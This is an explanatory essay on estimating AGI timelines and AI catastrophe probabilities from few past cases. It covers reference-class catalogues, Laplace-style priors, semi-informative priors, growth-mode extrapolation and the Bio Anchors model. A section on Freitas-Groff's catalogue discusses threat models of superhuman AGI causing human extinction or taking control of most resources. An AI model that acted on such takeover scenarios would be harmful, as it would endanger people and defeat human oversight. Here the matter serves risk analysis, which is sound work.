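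A forecaster with only a few comparable past cases can still use them systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, used experts' analogies to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. The experts listed as many analogies to a conflict as they could, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator, not the expert, then worked out the forecast from these answers.

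| Condition | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance, and working together didn't improve the results. The 60% figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because experts were not randomly assigned to have direct experience or several analogies in mind, and those who had both may have known more. With only eight conflicts, one or two well-chosen analogies could also have changed the averages substantially. The improvement from 32% to 46% is better evidence for the method itself, but more than half the forecasts were still wrong.

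A related study suggests that the analogies have to be real. *Elusive Conflict Experts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes how researchers told novices to imagine 100 situations similar to a conflict and say how many would end each way. The 89 sets of answers were no more accurate than ordinary guesses. Asking for a frequency evidently doesn't help someone who has no past cases to count. An AI forecaster who says "in 100 worlds like ours, ten would end in catastrophe" also has no past cases to count.

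The experts in that study were no better at judging when to trust themselves. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28% of the experts' 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. There is no sign that the experts were more accurate when they were confident, though the samples are too small to show that they were less accurate.

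No AGI forecaster has direct experience of a closely analogous case, so the 46% result is the more relevant one. It supports writing down several real comparisons and having someone else turn them into a number, or at least using a fixed rule to do so.

### A catalogue for AI catastrophe

The most thorough attempt to do this for AI risk is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collected dozens of estimates from six classes of past cases and used them to set a prior (a probability to hold before looking at the specific evidence) for human extinction caused by superhuman AGI. The table shows the estimates for the first fifty years. The arithmetic mean is an average that gives more weight to the estimates Freitas-Groff found more plausible. The geometric mean averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, so very small values pull it down much further.

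| Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Organisations | no extinction estimate | n/a | n/a |

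**New dominant species.** This class covers cases where a much more capable species arrives, and looks at the share of other species that die out. After humans spread across the world, half the species of megafauna (large animals) and 67% of the genera (groups of related species) disappeared. Other estimates come from projections of future mammal extinctions and from the harm that introduced mammals do to island birds. Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight, partly because people who worry about AI already use the comparison informally. One objection is that the animals died from hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI. The reply is that these are examples of a newcomer using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which an AI might also do.

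The **known extinction threats** class groups AI with other things that people argue could kill everyone, such as asteroids, supernovae, pandemics and nuclear war. It includes only threats whose probability someone has estimated from data. The highest estimate is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff expects this class to underestimate the risk from AI, because an AI with goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. However, these threats are well studied, and a more speculative one might deserve a lower number.

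Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and counted those that a reasonable observer might have feared would end humanity. None did, so the estimates depend only on the number of inventions counted and a standard formula for estimating a rate when no events have occurred, which the next section explains. The published figures imply a count of about seven by the strictest definition and about 80 by the loosest. A sample of seven can't rule out much. Even if each invention had carried a 49% chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all seven.

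Product defects have the best records in the catalogue, but they are the cases least like AGI. Recalls affected 58.5% of US car models within fifty years of production, regulators withdrew 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons, and the chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion. The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of nearly three billion because the class includes everything from a faulty part to a death.

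**AI systems so far.** Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the few recorded deaths from AI and extended them to eight billion. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers the result uninformative. (The document gives the top of the range as 0.104%, but that is the ten-year figure. Fifty years at the same yearly rate gives about 0.5%.)

Organisations such as governments and companies combine many minds and are in that sense more capable than any one person. They haven't driven individuals extinct, so this reference class covers only the share of resources they control. For example, US government spending is about 44% of the economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets.

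Freitas-Groff concludes that a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of 0.03% to 4%. For the share of humanity's present resources that AGI will control, the range is 5% to 60%, with a mean of 16% to 26%. The second result surprised Freitas-Groff because it makes an AI that reshapes the world far more likely than one that kills everyone. But AGI could control resources without taking them from people. Some of these estimates only project how much work machines will do, and people could remain in charge of the machines.

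### The choices behind the numbers

The choice of reference class makes the largest difference. The average for new dominant species is more than a thousand times the average for known extinction threats.

The choice of cases within a class matters nearly as much. Humans are the only species known to have caused extinctions on this scale, and Freitas-Groff asks how often any intelligent species does so. Dividing the human figure by the number of intelligent species gives an average per species.

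| Which species count as newly dominant | Share of megafauna species lost per arrival |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The eight great apes | 6.25% |
| About 450 primates | 0.11% |

The fossils are the same in every row. A forecaster who thinks AGI will be like chimpanzees should use the lower rows, and one who thinks it will be like humans should use the top row. The choice depends on whether AGI will have whatever made humans different, which is much of what people disagree about. Freitas-Groff sees arguments on both sides. Humans may be a special case, since no other species has done what they did, but they are also the most intelligent case, and superhuman AGI would be more intelligent still.

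Narrowing the class instead to places where humans arrived suddenly raises the rate. In the Americas and Australia, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. Anyone who expects AI to become powerful suddenly could argue that only the sudden arrivals count. Someone else might prefer to compare with other human species, such as the Neanderthals, because they lived much more as we do. Perhaps one of about 18 died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which would give a rate near 6%, but the causes are too uncertain to rely on that figure much.

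The arithmetic mean across all the classes is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, a more than hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the method of averaging. For two classes at 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-smallest value, which gives a few tiny numbers a lot of influence.

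The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. If a forecaster thinks each class has a 50% chance of being the right guide, the laws of probability give the arithmetic mean, 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when several people are estimating the same quantity with some error, as when experts disagree.

The document doesn't derive the two ends of the overall range, and some individual estimates fall above the range and others below it. The upper end, 1 in 6, almost exactly matches one row of the species table (67% of megafauna genera divided by the four genera of great apes), though this may be a coincidence.

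### The dispute over the "outside view"

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* also objects to people who name a reference class in an argument and treat the matter as settled. Freitas-Groff describes how someone can dismiss any objection by claiming that reference classes work even when they feel wrong. The other side can do the same with a different class, and the debate turns into what critics call reference class tennis.

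Using the catalogue, one debater could easily cite known threats and announce 0.005%, while another could cite the megafauna and announce 50%, each using a real class with real data. Freitas-Groff answers that reference classes should be a starting point for discussion, and that some are more plausible than others even when there are many. Publishing the classes side by side makes it harder for either debater to stop at a favourite, so Yudkowsky's complaint applies much more to people who cite one class than to the catalogue.

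His objection to loose comparisons is more serious, because none of the six classes has both a large sample and a close match. Car recalls provide a large sample but a remote match. The megafauna class seems large because so many species died, but they died after the same newcomer arrived, so the class is close to a sample of one as evidence about what newly dominant species do.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommends giving up the term “outside view”. He had once urged people to use the outside view much more, but came to think the term had lost its meaning. He quotes someone as saying that we must rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if we had seen many take-offs.

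Kokotajlo's list of things that people call the outside view includes extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a crowd of experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list for the inside view. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involve a reference class. Whatever the exact share, he worries that people cite studies that support forecasting from reference classes in some settings to justify methods those studies never tested.

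The catalogue partly supports him. Freitas-Groff describes the whole exercise as an outside view, but only some of the figures, such as those for drug withdrawals and island birds, come from counting how often something happened in similar cases. The bioterrorism figure comes from extending a curve far beyond any recorded attack, the estimates of AI's share of the economy come from projecting trends, and the figures for inventions come mostly from a formula. Each method can be reasonable, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

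Some readers of Kokotajlo's post defended the term. One argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to drop them. Another still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version of his advice, to say which method you mean, was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. The milder version is enough to fix the problem he describes.

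Others have defended the idea with an example whose past cases are earlier judgments. Some people argued that AI had matched the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers reach the power of a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to insects around 1990, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that machines had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. If people have had the same impression of such different machines, the latest impression deserves less trust. A critic replied that Bostrom's remark may have been a quip. The person who gave the example agreed that careful comparisons of AI and insect behaviour would make the older cases less relevant.

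Defenders of a catalogue mainly claim that a spread of classes limits which starting estimates are reasonable, even if no single class is convincing. Freitas-Groff argues that the results make AI extinction too likely to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of them don't support a probability above 50%. This limit is weak because it depends on which classes someone thought of, and a new one could extend the range. The range is also too wide to settle most disagreements. The superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and the experts' 6% both fall well inside it.

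The catalogue shows what a forecaster has to assume to justify an extreme starting point. A forecaster who starts at 50% has to treat the arrival of humans as the only relevant precedent and leave out the other apes, while one who starts at 1 in 100,000 has to treat AGI much like an asteroid. People can defend either position, but they have to use arguments about AI, and their estimate then depends on those arguments rather than on the reference class.

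### A procedure

The evidence supports a routine with four steps.

1. **List the classes before looking up their rates.** Someone who already knows the rates can pick the class that gives the desired answer. As Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, explain, the Good Judgment Project's training used a similar order, with several reference classes first and the details of the case afterwards.
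2. **State the causal similarity.** For each class, write down why the same causes should operate in the new case, and where they might not. For the megafauna, the similarity is that a more capable newcomer takes what it needs. The main difference is that people design AI, while no mammoth designed a human.
3. **Report every class, with its number of independent cases.** This includes the ones that give inconvenient answers. For the megafauna, the number of newcomers is one, however many species died.
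4. **Publish the weights and vary them.** Readers can then see which choices matter, and substitute their own.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives 40% of the weight to new dominant species, 30% to known threats, 20% to earlier inventions and 10% to product defects. With the arithmetic means from the catalogue, the chance of extinction within fifty years is 3.7%. Moving half of the species weight to known threats lowers it only to 2.4%. With the original weights, replacing the species average with the figure for humans alone raises the chance to 21%, while using the figure for all primates lowers it to 1.1%. The forecaster should publish the 1.1% and the 21% next to the 3.7%, and spend the remaining effort on whether AGI is more like humans or like primates in general.

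## Computing a probability from very few cases, or none

After choosing a class of past cases, forecasters have to turn it into a probability. With hundreds of cases, they can use the fraction in which the event happened. Forecasts about AI usually rest on two or three cases, or concern an event that has never happened, and the formulas for those situations are less familiar. Each can be derived in a few lines, and the derivation shows how much the answer depends on an assumption.

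### Will the next case fall inside the range?

Suppose three comparable projects took 6, 8 and 10 years, and a fourth is about to start. The chance that the fourth will also take between 6 and 10 years is only 50%.

The calculation assumes that the four projects are exchangeable, meaning we have no reason to think one order of their outcomes is more likely than another. The new project is then equally likely to take any of the four places in order of length. It falls outside the range of the earlier three if it is the shortest or the longest, so the chance of that is 2/4. With n past cases, the chance that the next falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution, provided ties are rare.

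A forecaster needs 19 past cases before the range from the lowest to the highest outcome can serve as a 90% range for the next case. Seymour Fox gave Kahneman's textbook team a range of seven to ten years. If he was remembering five finished projects, the next team to finish had a one in three chance of falling outside that range.

Forecasters who want a 95% range from three cases have to assume a shape for the distribution. If the durations follow a normal distribution, the range is the average of the past cases plus or minus k times their sample standard deviation, where k = t√(1 + 1/n) and n is the number of past cases. The square root allows for error in the average. The value of t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and it allows for the chance that the cases happened to fall close together, making the spread look too small. For three cases, t is 4.30 and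 the square root is 1.155, so k is 4.97.

| Past cases | Chance the next falls outside their range | k for a 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 15.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.37 |
| 19 | 10% | 2.16 |
| Very many | near 0% | 1.96 |

With three cases, a range of ±1.96 standard deviations contains the next value only 77% of the time. Many people remember 1.96 from a statistics course and use it regardless of the sample size.

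The three projects average 8 years with a standard deviation of 2, so the 95% range for a fourth project runs from −2 to 18 years. As with ranges of dates, working with logarithms avoids the negative number, and the range becomes about 2 to 28 years. This is much wider than the 6 to 10 years that the three projects took, and it still assumes that the fourth resembles them.

### Events that have never happened

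If an event has not occurred in n trials, its observed frequency is zero. But a new aircraft can still crash after three safe flights, so a forecaster needs an estimate other than zero.

The best-known method comes from the French mathematician Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

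1. If the chance is p, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. All values of p started out equally likely, so after those n trials each value deserves weight in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of p under these weights, which is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, both taken from 0 to 1.
4. The integrals equal 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and 1/(n + 1), so the answer is 1/(n + 2).

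Laplace's rule gives the same answer as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and then taking the frequency. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more initial weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, because many kinds of event almost always or almost never happen. It amounts to adding half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for an event that has not occurred in n trials.

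The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the event's probability instead of an estimate. The limit is the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of n trials without the event, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln(0.05), or 3.0, and the limit is about 3/n.

| Method | After 10 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
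| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Laplace | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 30% | 3% |

(The approximation is rough for ten trials, where the exact limit is 26%.)

More data usually brings the estimates of people with different priors closer together. If the event has never occurred, the gap between the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates shrinks in percentage points as the record grows, but Laplace's estimate stays about twice as large. That factor of two matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster.

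Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior for the catalogue's earlier inventions. The strictest count includes about seven, which gives an estimate of roughly 0.5/8, or 6%. Laplace's rule would have given 1/9, or 11%. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the prior.

### Seventy years without AGI

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, there have been 70 trials without AGI, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/72 for the next year.

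For the next m years, we multiply the yearly chances that AGI does not arrive:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that AGI does arrive is therefore m/(n + m + 1). For the next ten years that is 10/81, or 12%.

Counting in months instead of years changes the answer only to 12.5%, but defining a trial as an amount of research instead of a period of time changes it much more. With a long record, the formula gives roughly the number of future trials divided by all trials, past and future. The next ten years are an eighth of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036, but they could easily contain half of all the AI research done by 2036, because the field is growing. That would happen if the total amount of research doubled over the decade, which takes growth of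 about 7% a year, and the chance of AGI would then rise to about 50%. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* is the most thorough application of these formulas to AGI. In the data its author, Davidson (2021), favours, the number of AI papers was growing by 11.4% a year. At that rate, the total nearly triples in ten years and the chance is 66%.

Both ways of counting depend on doubtful assumptions about research. Counting years assumes that AGI was as likely to be developed in 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, as in 2026. Counting researchers assumes that the hundred-thousandth person working in a given year adds as much to the chance of AGI as the first.

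One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached a similar result by a different argument. If the number of people interested in AI timing keeps doubling until AGI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI to be about one doubling away. This is nearly Laplace's rule with people as the trials. Anyone who had applied it at each earlier doubling would have given AGI an even chance of arriving before the next one, and AGI would have failed to arrive each time.

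### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule works worst at the beginning. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% if each month counts as a trial. Anyone who knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time would have rejected these numbers. Davidson, who wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that the high starting probabilities still raise the estimate today, because seventy years of failure only partly correct them.

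The proposed remedy keeps Laplace's method of updating but starts from a more sensible place. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and since then has heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and whether AGI existed yet. AGI here means one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The forecast needs four inputs:

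- a start date, from which failures begin to count
- a definition of a trial
- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds
- the number of "virtual successes", v, which sets how strongly the forecaster holds to the first-trial probability as failures accumulate

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version are special cases with N = 2, where v is 1 for Laplace and 1/2 for Jeffreys.

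Two coins, one known to be fair and one with an unknown bias, illustrate what v does. Both start with a 50% chance of heads. After ten tails in a row, the fair coin's chance is still 50%, which corresponds to an infinite v, while the unknown coin's chance falls to 1 in 12 if v is 1. Davidson chose v by asking which updates seem reasonable. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/100, then after 50 years of failure it falls to 1/600 with v of 0.1, to 1/150 with v of 1, and to 1/105 with v of 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large, because the failure was never very surprising, and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and so prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

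When v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). A first-trial probability of 1/N then implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. This makes 1/N easier to judge, because people have better intuitions about how long a project might take than about its chance of success in a single year.

#### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability, with a calendar year as the trial.

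| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields are trying to build now | Perhaps ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
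| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settled them | About 1/170 |

The conjectures have the best data but seem least like AGI. The ambitious technologies seem most like it, but the list includes only successes, and the cautious estimate tries to correct for that bias. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. That central figure implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives within its first century of research. After 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

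The start date has a limited effect on the estimate. At 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 only to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would lower the chance to 0.22%, but this counts a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 add up to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

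#### Counting research and computing as trials

The research version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. Each 1% takes more work than the last, so this definition builds in diminishing returns. It also spreads the probability over many decades, whereas counting every researcher-year equally would concentrate most of it in about twenty years.

Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as if each calendar year were one trial. AI was growing at about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%.

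The computing version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI training run to date. Falling prices and rising budgets produce many such trials, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises to 15%, partly because half the weight goes to a late start date. The table shows the estimates.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
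| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, Davidson gives each definition 30% of the initial weight and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. These weights change with the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two rules, one that assigned an 80% chance to AGI by 2020 and one that assigned 1%. When 2020 ends without AGI, the first rule's weight falls from 50% to 17%.

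The combined central estimate is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The cautious set of inputs gives 1% and 5%, and the aggressive set gives 18% and 35%.

#### How much does failure so far tell us?

In this framework, researchers' long failure to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far away, though people often cite it as strong evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years without success reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must either have expected from the start that it would probably take many centuries or be relying on other evidence.

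The sooner someone expected success, the more continued failure should make them doubt that success is possible. Suppose someone in 1956 had given AGI a first-trial probability of 1/10 and a 20% chance of being impossible. By 2020 that person should have considered it 67% likely to be impossible. Davidson takes this as a reason to avoid such high starting values.

The framework also casts doubt on the rule of thumb that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. This is Laplace's rule applied to durations. Someone who used it on a month-old building would expect the building to last about another month, although most buildings stand for decades. The rule of thumb becomes reasonable only when something has already lasted much longer than anyone expected.

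### Objections to the framework

The chance that research succeeds varies from year to year. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because researchers had to solve other problems first. Davidson therefore tried a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The central calendar-year estimate rose only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, so the simpler model seems adequate.

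This reassurance depends on holding the chance of AGI within the first century fixed and assuming nothing about how many achievements remain. If a forecaster instead applies Laplace's rule to each achievement and believes that three independent ones were still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.8%, and the chance by 2120 is 22%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, argued that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and called the result useless. The complaint is fair if we take the trials literally. But a forecaster can leave out the trials and say that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century of serious research. That claim is meaningful and leads to the same forecast, though any particular percentage is still hard to defend.

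The framework's most serious limitation is that it leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson did this deliberately, to find a starting point before considering that evidence. In 2021 the missing evidence seemed to make AGI in the next few years less likely, so Davidson also calculated the forecast assuming AGI had not arrived by 2025. This lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

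The lower figure, 4.6%, now applies, but the calculation treats 2021 to 2025 as five more years of failure, even though AI systems improved enormously in that time. A forecaster can still start from 4.6%, but should rely on the calculation much less than in 2021.

The method has not been tested against history, so its calibration is unknown. Davidson suggested applying it to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, and checking how often they arrived on time. When staff at the research group Epoch AI weighted five quantitative models of AI timelines by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 28% and gave 50% to a model that estimates how much computation AGI would need.

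### Extrapolating from three growth modes

The economist Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each period, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the period before. From these three cases, Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new period of growth might begin within the next century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

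Growth by a factor of 250 takes about eight doublings. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) estimated that the economy doubles every 15 years, so eight doublings would take 120 years. By that account, the industrial mode had already lasted about a century. A successor a hundred times faster would double output roughly every 55 days.

Three modes give only two speed-ups between modes. Even if the next speed-up is exchangeable with those two, it has a two in three chance of falling outside the range between them. Both were around a hundredfold, but two numbers can easily be close by luck. If we assume the speed-ups follow a normal distribution, perhaps on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the next one extends 15.6 sample standard deviations either side of the average of the first two.

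The forecast also changed quickly. In June 1998 Hanson expected the transition within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000 he expected it within a century, with a doubling time of days, although the economy had not entered a new mode in between. Such forecasts are sensitive to the choice of data and curves, and much of the data is uncertain, because Hanson started from a series that relied on population estimates for the distant past and then revised its prehistoric figures.

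Even the number of cases can be disputed. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but points out that this could reflect continuous acceleration rather than a new growth mode, in which case there would be no separate modes to count.

Epoch AI describes a model that turns this history into an AI timeline by estimating how many times the economy will double before the next change of mode. One version assumes an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a change per doubling is known and constant. Another uses a Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for much longer waits. Laplace's rule produces a Pareto distribution when the trials become very short. With only two completed modes, there is little evidence to favor either version. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030,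 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. Those figures also depend on an assumption about how likely it is that AI will cause the next change or soon follow from it, which can't be derived from economic history.

### What the formulas leave to judgement

All these calculations require the forecaster to assume that the next case is exchangeable with the past ones, or that each trial has the same chance. A small sample can't confirm this. Three exchangeable cases will appear in rising order one time in six, so a forecaster who sees durations of 6, 8 and 10 years can't tell whether projects are getting slower. The growth rates of Hanson's three modes also rise in order. If that is a real trend, the rates are not exchangeable, and the next one should be higher than all three. A forecaster can still treat the speed-ups from one mode to the next as exchangeable, but needs an economic argument for doing so.

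The forecaster also has to choose a prior, which largely determines the estimate when there are few cases. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to 300 imaginary years of research, 299 of them failures. The real record since 1956 adds only 70 more failures. After those 70 years, someone who began at 1/100 would put the yearly chance of AGI at 1/170, while someone who began at 1/1,000 would put it at 1/1,070. After 3,000 years without AGI, their estimates would be much closer, at 1/3,100 and 1/4,000.

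The next table uses the same fact, that AGI has not arrived by 2026, to calculate the chance that it arrives in the next ten years.

| Prior | What counts as a trial | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Research, if the total doubles by 2036 | 50% |
| Laplace | Years since 2000 | 27% |
| Laplace | Years since 1956 | 12% |
| Jeffreys | Years since 1956 | 6% |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | Years since 1956 | 6% |
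| First-trial probability 1/300 | Years since 1956 | 3% |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000 | Years since 1956 | 0.9% |

The top rows are the least credible, because Laplace's prior gives far too high a probability of success in the first years of research. Even without them, the highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest. A forecaster who reports one of these numbers should state the prior and the definition of a trial, so that readers who disagree with either can quickly recalculate it. Narrowing the range requires evidence that the formulas leave out, such as how AI systems improve and what they still can't do.

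## Building a detailed model and deciding how far to trust it

A detailed model can use evidence that the small-sample formulas leave out, such as how quickly AI systems are improving and what they cost to train. The forecaster then has to decide how far the model should move the estimate from the base rate.

### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps for an expert who has both a reference class and some knowledge of the case at hand.

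1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Assess r, the correlation between predictions of this kind and what later happens. It is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

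Suppose that comparable technologies took 30 years on average, a forecaster who has studied AI closely expects AGI in 5 years, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.3 × (5 − 30), or 22.5 years. Making the same correction on a logarithmic scale gives about 17.5 years.

The correction is large because intuitive estimates usually ignore how unpredictable the outcome is. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor finds a novel more impressive than 95% of similar manuscripts and so predicts sales in the top 5%, though he would admit that book sales are very hard to predict. A forecaster who has already moved from 5 years to 15 to allow for this unpredictability should not apply the formula to the 15-year estimate.

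A forecaster who follows the formula will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept this drawback, arguing that forecasters can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't happen.

#### Where r comes from

Forecasters with long records can calculate r, but a short record gives only a very rough estimate. If ten past forecasts show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the corrected estimate for AGI could be anywhere from 10 to 40 years. Estimating r to within 0.1 would take more than 300 forecasts.

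Kahneman and Tversky suggest two substitutes. An expert can place the task on a scale that runs from very predictable things, such as temperature, to very unpredictable ones, such as stock prices. Or the expert can guess how often they would correctly say which of two cases will have the higher outcome. For AI, this could mean guessing how often they would correctly say which of two technologies will arrive first. If the guess is 65%, r is roughly 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.3. This shortcut is crude. If the quantities follow a normal distribution, 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which changes the 22.5 years to about 19.

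Both substitutes rely on the expert's memory, and people tend to remember their successes and to think in hindsight that events were predictable. Kahneman and Tversky also say that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

The value of r also determines how wide the forecaster's range should be. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class, or about 95% as wide when r is 0.3. If the class spans several decades, a forecaster who accepts an r of 0.3 can't consistently give a range of a few years. Anyone who wants a much narrower range needs a reason to think AGI is more predictable than an r of 0.3 implies, and forecasters build detailed models to try to provide one.

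### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, was the most influential AI timelines model of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and how soon anyone would have that much available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a reassessment from February 2026, describes the method:

1. Start from the largest AI model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.
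2. Project how fast spending on training will grow and how fast computing will get cheaper.
3. Add algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation. The combined total is called effective compute.
4. Estimate the requirement for AGI by taking a weighted average of five guesses, such as one based on the computing capacity of a human brain.
5. Find the date when the supply reaches the requirement.

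The median was in the 2050s. Cotra moved to 2040 by 2022. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

By 2026, forecasters could compare most of the inputs with real data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year.

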